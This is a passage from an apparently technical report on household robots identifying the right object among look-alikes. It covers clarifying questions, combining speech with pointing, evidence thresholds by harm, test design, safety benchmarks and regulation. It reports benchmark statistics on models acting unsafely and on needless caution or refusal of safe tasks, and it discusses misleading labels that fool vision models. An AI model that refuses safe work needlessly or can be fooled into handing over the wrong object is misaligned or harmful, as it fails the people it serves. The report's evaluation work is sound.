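The robot asks a question when the gain from asking outweighs the burden of interrupting the person. This approach has two shortcomings that matter for the shelf. It gives bringing the wrong can the same value as bringing nothing, and it allows only one question, after which the robot has to grasp even though an 11% chance of error remains. A household version should be able to ask again or stop.

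The question must also describe the object rather than repeat its label. If the robot has mistaken the disinfectant for hairspray and asks, "Shall I bring the hairspray?", the person says yes and the robot brings the disinfectant. Asking "The blue can on the left?" gives the person a chance to notice the mistake. Zhang and colleagues instructed their question writer not to mention highlighted objects or object numbers, because the person can't see the robot's markings. Their planner also doesn't confirm an object that other objects block, because the robot's view of it is unreliable.

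The robot can show the person the object instead of describing it. In a demonstration, the Fetch robot picked up an object it was unsure about, held it in front of its camera for a VLM to check, and turned to a person if doubt remained. Showing the object directly to the person would be a stronger check, because the VLM might repeat the original error. Both checks require grasping a possibly wrong object, which is acceptable for a closed can of disinfectant but not for something fragile or sharp.

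### Combining speech with pointing

People often point while they speak, which gives the robot evidence that printed labels can't alter. MIGU, a system Lu, Xiao and Hsu presented in September 2026, combines speech and pointing. A VLM proposes objects that fit the words and gives each a confidence. Separately, the software tracks the hand and calculates how well its direction fits each point in the scene, allowing for the distance between the person's eye and fingertip. It multiplies each object's confidence by the best fit found on that object, then scales the results to add up to one.

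For example, a sticker might lead the VLM to give the hairspray a probability of 0.3 and the disinfectant 0.7. If the person's gesture fits the hairspray four times as well as the disinfectant, multiplying gives 1.2 and 0.7, so the hairspray's probability rises to 63%. That lead is small enough to justify a question, but without the gesture the robot would have preferred the wrong can.

In 100 real scenes, MIGU identified the right target 83% of the time. Accuracy fell to 46% without the gesture and 51% without the words. The right target was among the top two candidates in 95% of scenes, so asking one question to distinguish between them could in principle raise accuracy to nearly 95%.

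On a wheeled humanoid robot, asking for clarification raised the share of successful plans from 83.3% to 91.7%, or from 20 to 22 of 24 trials (eight tasks, each repeated three times). In one of these tasks, the robot asked for clarification when, after combining speech and gesture, it gave the two most likely bottles probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41.

Pointing is little help in telling apart two cans that touch. MIGU assumes an error of about 0.044 radians in a person's viewing direction, which is 9 cm at 2 metres, more than the width of a typical spray can. The person would have to come closer or add a word such as "left".

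MIGU's probabilities also include the VLM's stated confidence without correction. Lu, Xiao and Hsu say that calibrating this confidence would take a huge dataset, but Zhang and colleagues' estimates still worked with about 1,000 past images. A builder who wants to use MIGU's probabilities to decide when the robot should ask should at least check them against known answers.

### When the person answers carelessly

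All these methods treat the person as the final authority. KnowNo's guarantee depends on accurate answers, and MIGU's planner assumes that a reply always fits the intended object. In the main Fetch trials, a human evaluator confirmed the objects, and the researchers assumed that this evaluator was reliable. The results therefore can't show how often a tired or distracted person would approve the wrong object.

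A rough bound shows what such errors would cost. If the robot asks in a share h of requests, and a share c of the answers is wrong, the guaranteed success rate falls from 1 − ε to

1 − ε − h × c

With an error allowance of 10%, questions in 40% of requests and wrong answers to 5% of those questions, the guaranteed success rate drops from 90% to 88%. With an allowance of 15%, questions in 77.5% of requests, as in KnowNo, and 10% wrong answers, it drops from 85% to about 77%. The share of wrong answers probably rises with the share of requests that prompt a question, since someone who has to confirm nearly every request may start saying yes without looking. Beyond some point, extra questions could make the robot less safe.

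The usual measures of burden don't account for what a person was doing when the robot interrupted. Yuan and colleagues report that people had to intervene in 6% of steps with their system in the cup task, compared with 10% when people watched the robot and stepped in as they saw fit. But they count every question as one step, the same as a moment of remote control.

A builder can measure careless approval in a supervised trial. The robot occasionally offers the disinfectant when the person has asked for hairspray, and an observer counts how often the person accepts it. The trial should last long enough for the novelty to wear off, and it should compare spoken questions with holding up the can. It should also include confirmation requests that the person never answers, after which the robot should leave both cans on the shelf.

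## Matching the checks to the harm and testing the whole robot

People will put up with only so many questions, so the robot should save most of them for requests where the wrong object could hurt somebody. Bringing the wrong medicine could put someone in hospital, whereas a mistake with a towel just means a second trip. The scheme below is reasoned from the evidence in earlier sections and isn't an established standard, and a builder should adapt it to the household.

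### A scheme for four requests

Let H be the harm of handing over the wrong object and c the burden of asking a question, measured in the same units. If the leading candidate is the target with probability p, and the person always answers correctly, acting without asking is better when

(1 − p)H < c, which means p > 1 − c/H

With penalties of 2 points for a question and 50 for a wrong object, this gives the 96% calculated for the Fetch robot. If the wrong towel is 3 times as bad as a question, the robot could fetch a towel without asking at 67% confidence. The threshold would rise to 95% for a cup if the wrong one is 20 times as bad as a question, 99.9% for a cleaning product if it is 1,000 times as bad, and 99.999% for medicine if it is 100,000 times as bad.

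These multiples are invented, but any realistic ones would create the same problem. Conformal error limits this strict would need at least 999 calibration scenes for cleaning products and 99,999 for medicines, more than anyone will collect in one home. So for these two dangerous requests, the scheme requires particular kinds of evidence, however confident the robot is.

| Request | Harm from the wrong object | Can it be undone? | Evidence before handing it over | When to refuse |
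| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A towel | A short delay | Yes | One good visual match | Nothing passes the minimum score |
| Anna's cup | Annoyance, sometimes infection or a broken keepsake | Usually | A match to photographs of the cup, or Anna's mark on it | No cup matches, or two match and nobody answers |
| A cleaning product | Injured skin or eyes, a ruined surface, toxic gas from mixing products | Only before use | Appearance and label agree, and a barcode or a person confirms the product | The label is missing, contradicts the appearance or suggests a refill |
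| A medicine | A missed dose, an overdose or an allergic reaction | Often not, once swallowed | Product, strength and patient's name match, and an adult reads the package | Any detail is unreadable or doesn't match, or the pills are loose |

The robot should follow the strictest row that applies to any candidate it hasn't ruled out, rather than choose a row from the request alone. Someone may ask for a bottle of water when a similar bottle of drain cleaner stands beside it. A request for hairspray from the shelf calls for the cleaning-product checks because the robot could plausibly pick up the disinfectant instead.

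Most of the harm comes from handing the object over, so the robot can reasonably pick up a closed can to read its barcode. Chen and colleagues already separate the two steps. After lifting an object, their robot carries it away only if a VLM confirms its identity and other checks confirm the grip and the lift. But the VLM compares the lifted object with the one the robot selected, so the disinfectant would pass if the robot had selected it by mistake. Checking a dangerous product requires an outside reference, such as the barcode of the product the person asked for.

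A robot's repeated confidence that it has found Anna's cup is poor evidence that it has. *RoboFind* (2026) describes a robot that searches for one person's belongings among others of the same kind. When GPT-6 Astra controlled the search alone, it settled on the wrong object in six trials, each time after deciding to stop three times in a row. The full system also compared each find with stored pictures. The comparison rejected wrong objects, but in one trial the system was unsure about the correct suitcase and ran out of time. If the robot were looking for Anna's cup, running out of time would be better than choosing the wrong cup.

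Anna should put her mark on the side of the cup. In one *RoboQuest* (2026) task, identical mugs have labels underneath, and the robot spills their contents when it lifts or tilts them to read the labels.

*Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) records a robot asking about medicine boxes with questions such as "Do you mean the object on the right with a colorful pattern?" In one exchange, the person replied with the name of a digestive medicine, and the robot repeated its question. A yes would confirm only the box's position and pattern, so a robot handling medicine should also read out the printed name and strength while it holds up the box.

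### What to count

A robot can pass tests of its separate parts and still fail as a whole. According to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), some AI agents reliably approve valid actions when they receive all the evidence, but succeed far less often when they have to gather it and act themselves. A test of the whole robot should therefore run from the spoken request to the handover and count five outcomes:

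- Wrong-object grasp: the robot picks up an object other than the target, even if it later puts it back.
- Wrong delivery: the robot hands over an object other than the target.
- Missed target: the target is there, but the robot reports it missing or gives up.
- Needless question: the robot asks although the request and the available evidence point to one object.
- Correct deferral: the robot refrains from grasping because the target is absent or the evidence can't separate the candidates.

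An observer or a simulator has to record wrong deliveries, since the robot's log won't show them. If the robot lifts a can to read its barcode, the tester should record that separately, because counting the lift as an error would make the safer procedure look worse.

The next table compares two imaginary robots. Each receives 100 clear requests, 80 with the target present and 20 with it absent. A robot succeeds if it delivers the target or correctly defers.

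| Outcome | Robot A | Robot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successes | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong-object grasps | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong deliveries | 0 | 10 |
| Missed targets | 10 | 0 |
| Needless questions | 25 | 0 |
| Correct deferrals | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Both robots succeeded in 90% of trials. When the target was absent, Robot B handed over the wrong object half the time, and in six other trials it picked up a wrong object before finding the right one. A test that always included the target would make Robot B look better than Robot A, with 80 successes out of 80 compared with 70.

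Published results can hide identity errors in the same way. *World Action Agent* (2026) describes a robot that had to move a patterned bowl from a cabinet. The robot lost track of the bowl, approached another one on the stove and later tried to grasp a ramekin. The episode counts as one failure in the success rate, just like an episode in which the gripper closed on nothing.

A high average can also come from easy cases. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026) tested a camera system that checks whether laboratory equipment is in the right place. The system was right in 389 of 406 observations, or 95.8%. But it recognised one aluminium block in only 14 of 29 images and mistook it for a similar block in the other 15. It was right in all 145 observations of five empty positions, which raised the average without testing its ability to tell similar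 objects apart.

Needless questions are harder to count because people disagree about which requests are clear. In *CATWAY* (2026), a study of when robots should act, the author judged the test requests without seeing the intended labels. These judgements matched the labels for all 150 impossible requests, but for only 34 of the 40 kitchen requests meant to be clear and 36 of the 40 meant to be ambiguous. At least two people should therefore label the requests before the trials begin.

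Tests should also measure unsafe action and unnecessary caution separately. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose a suitable response to a scene, such as proceeding, refusing, asking for clarification or adding a precaution. With still images, Claude Opus 5.5 went ahead in 4.6% of the cases that called for caution and was needlessly cautious in 49.2% of the safe ones. Safety training cut the small model Qwen3.5-4B's rate of going ahead when it shouldn't have from 64.7% to 7.0%, but raised its rate of needless caution from 1.9% to 17.4%. In scenes that unfolded over several images, the trained model never went ahead when it shouldn't have, but it was needlessly cautious in 71.9% of the safe cases.

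### How many trials are enough

Suppose the robot completes 300 independent trials without a wrong-object grasp. If its true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

After n trials without an error, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 trials. At ten fetches a day, a 1% error rate means one wrong-object grasp every ten days on average. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to establish that. Lowering the limit to one error a year would take about 10,900 trials without an error. A single error in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

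The upper limit for a dangerous group of objects can be much higher than the overall limit. If only 20 of the 300 trials involved medicine, the upper limit for medicine alone is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. A builder should therefore decide how many trials each row of the scheme needs before testing.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the household's normal requests. The earlier tests with misleading text, single changes in appearance and swapped instructions for VLAs contain far more difficult scenes than daily life does. Their results need to be reported separately, because combining them with ordinary trials would produce a rate that describes neither.

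Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Three hundred trials in one kitchen share its lighting, its shelves and the products the family buys. More trials there won't reveal that the robot confuses two brands of spray the family doesn't own. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, has a similar problem. Its 11,480 episodes cover only eleven tasks, and repeated episodes keep the objects in the same positions. Alt therefore bases the uncertainty estimates on differences between the tasks.

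A builder can treat homes the same way. If the builder tests k randomly chosen homes and finds none with a combination of objects that reliably fools the robot, the 95% upper limit for the share of homes with such a combination is 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

| Homes tested, all without an error | Upper limit for the share of problem homes |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Spreading 300 trials over 30 homes reveals more about how the robot will do in untested homes than running them all in one, but it leaves only ten trials per home. If the robot makes a mistake in 5% of fetches in one of those homes, there is only a 40% chance of seeing at least one mistake in ten trials. The builder therefore needs many homes and many trials in each. Simulation can supply some of the trials if it includes realistic packaging and physical grasping.

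### What current safety benchmarks measure

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks first tested how models judge danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes the original version, which includes questions based on injuries reported by hospitals. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo gave the desired answer about 90% of the time on these questions. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), ASIMOV-2.0 covered more kinds of injury and added videos, as well as questions about a robot's physical limits. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) reports that models did worse with images and video than with text.

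The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests a model that directs a robot. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities: refusing tasks that break operating rules, stopping after a fault or when a person comes too close, not giving the VLA tasks it is unlikely to manage, and asking for help when the instruction or scene is unclear. Asking for help is the closest of these to choosing the right can. However, a sticker can make the wrong choice look clear, and the description doesn't mention misleading cues.

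Google DeepMind introduced this benchmark in July 2026 with the Gemini Robotics 2 models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports progress in following safety limits and detecting people nearby, but not how often the robots grasp the wrong object. The company's page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the feature that stops the robot near people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system."

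Other recent benchmarks have the robot carry out the whole action. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve VLMs control of a simulated arm in 91 dangerous household scenes. When asked only whether an instruction was risky, ten of the models recognised the danger more than 87% of the time. When the models controlled the arm, only two refused in more than 70% of episodes. GPT-6 Astra judged 89.0% of the instructions risky but caused harm in 39.2% of episodes. A model's answers to safety questions are therefore weak evidence of how it will act when it controls a robot.

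The worst results came from poisoning scenes, in which the robot had to put a closed bottle of medicine or cleaner beside food, or within reach of a baby or a kitten. The models caused harm in 61.1% of these episodes and refused in only 6.7%. So even when the robot has identified the right medicine, it still has to check where it is putting the bottle and who can reach it.

A robot can also cause little harm because it isn't capable of much. Qwen3-VL-235B caused harm in only 2.9% of the dangerous episodes, but it failed the task in 93.8%. When Chang and colleagues trained the VLA π0.5 on harmless versions of the tasks, its harm rate rose from 19.0% to 34.6%. They therefore also report how often each model completes safe tasks. They don't report wrong-object grasps separately. If the robot picks up the wrong bottle and neither reaches the goal nor causes the specified harm, the episode counts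 as a failure.

Two benchmarks come closer to testing object identity. In one *SayDo* task, somebody asks for a mug that is only a picture on a monitor, and reaching for it damages the screen. Across six models, none of the 60 answers in the simplest chat version was unsafe, but 30 of the 60 simulator episodes were. The task tests whether a model mistakes an image for a real object, but not whether it can choose between two real objects when one has a misleading label.

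*HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) counts placing a look-alike pair of scissors as a harmful event. The team has run only 15 of 60 planned trials and hasn't yet analysed the harmful events, but the first results include wrong-object errors. A card shown once at the start named the forceps to leave behind, and the robot took those forceps in two of the six runs that reached the next step.

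None of these benchmarks has the robot choose between two real, similar objects while printed text, colour or background suggests the wrong one. Iranmanesh and Liu's sticker experiment tested misleading text up to the grasp, but only in one older pipeline and without a misleading label on a real product. For now, builders have to add such scenes to their own tests.

A good benchmark score doesn't certify a robot either. *ARC* (2026) notes that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour and doesn't determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

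### What the rules require

Standards and laws for household robots were mostly developed to address physical injury caused by the robot itself. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most of the research concerned physical safety and that safety standards lagged behind the technology.

The main international standard for these robots is ISO 13482, whose current edition was published in 2014. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes the planned replacement, which was still awaiting approval in June 2026. The replacement covers service robots for personal and commercial use and excludes industrial and medical ones. Its public summary mentions physical contact with people and functional safety (the reliability of protective functions), but not identifying objects. The detailed clauses may include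 requirements that the summary leaves out, so a builder should check the full text and whether the new edition has been published.

China is also preparing rules. In October 2026, Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reported that regulators had approved six national standards, including one on how humanoid robots perceive their surroundings. On 2 December, the industry ministry announced plans for mandatory standards on ethical design, electrical safety and mechanical safety, with comments open from 3 to 9 December. The Xinhua news agency's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) mentions privacy, emotional dependence and tracing responsibility, but not robots fetching the wrong object.

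The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the old machinery directive on 20 January 2027, but it may not cover every home robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment directive covers them, and its list of definitions doesn't include "household appliance". A manufacturer needs legal advice on whether a robot that fetches objects is an excluded appliance. If it is, other product laws apply instead.

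Where the regulation applies, the manufacturer must assess the risks, taking into account how likely and how severe an injury would be. The regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so the wrong medicine could qualify, but the wrong towel normally wouldn't. The table below applies the requirements to the shelf, and its last column is an interpretation, not settled law.

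| Subject | What the regulation requires | What it could mean for the robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception errors | Faults and errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations | Choosing the disinfectant may count, although the recogniser worked as designed |
| Foreseeable misuse | The design must allow for unintended uses that result from readily predictable behaviour | People will approve questions without looking, and children will ask for medicine |
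| Tampering with the robot | Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data, and the robot must record interventions in its software | This covers altered software, but a sticker on a can doesn't change the software |
| Deception from outside | Where appropriate to the risks, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties | This is the most likely place for a deliberately misleading label |

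Some duties depend on whether the regulation treats the identity check as a safety function, meaning one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Ordinary object recognition may not qualify, but a check that stops the robot from handing over the wrong medicine might. If that check uses machine learning and its behaviour is fully or partially "self-evolving", the robot needs one of the stricter approval procedures. Its maker must also ensure that the data behind safety decisions can be recorded and kept for a year. A log of crops, scores, labels and answers would help meet this requirement and find faults.

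The provisions on risk assessment, control systems and tampering don't specify a permitted rate of wrong-object grasps, how many homes to test in, or when the robot must ask the user. The manufacturer has to choose those limits and justify them in the risk assessment.
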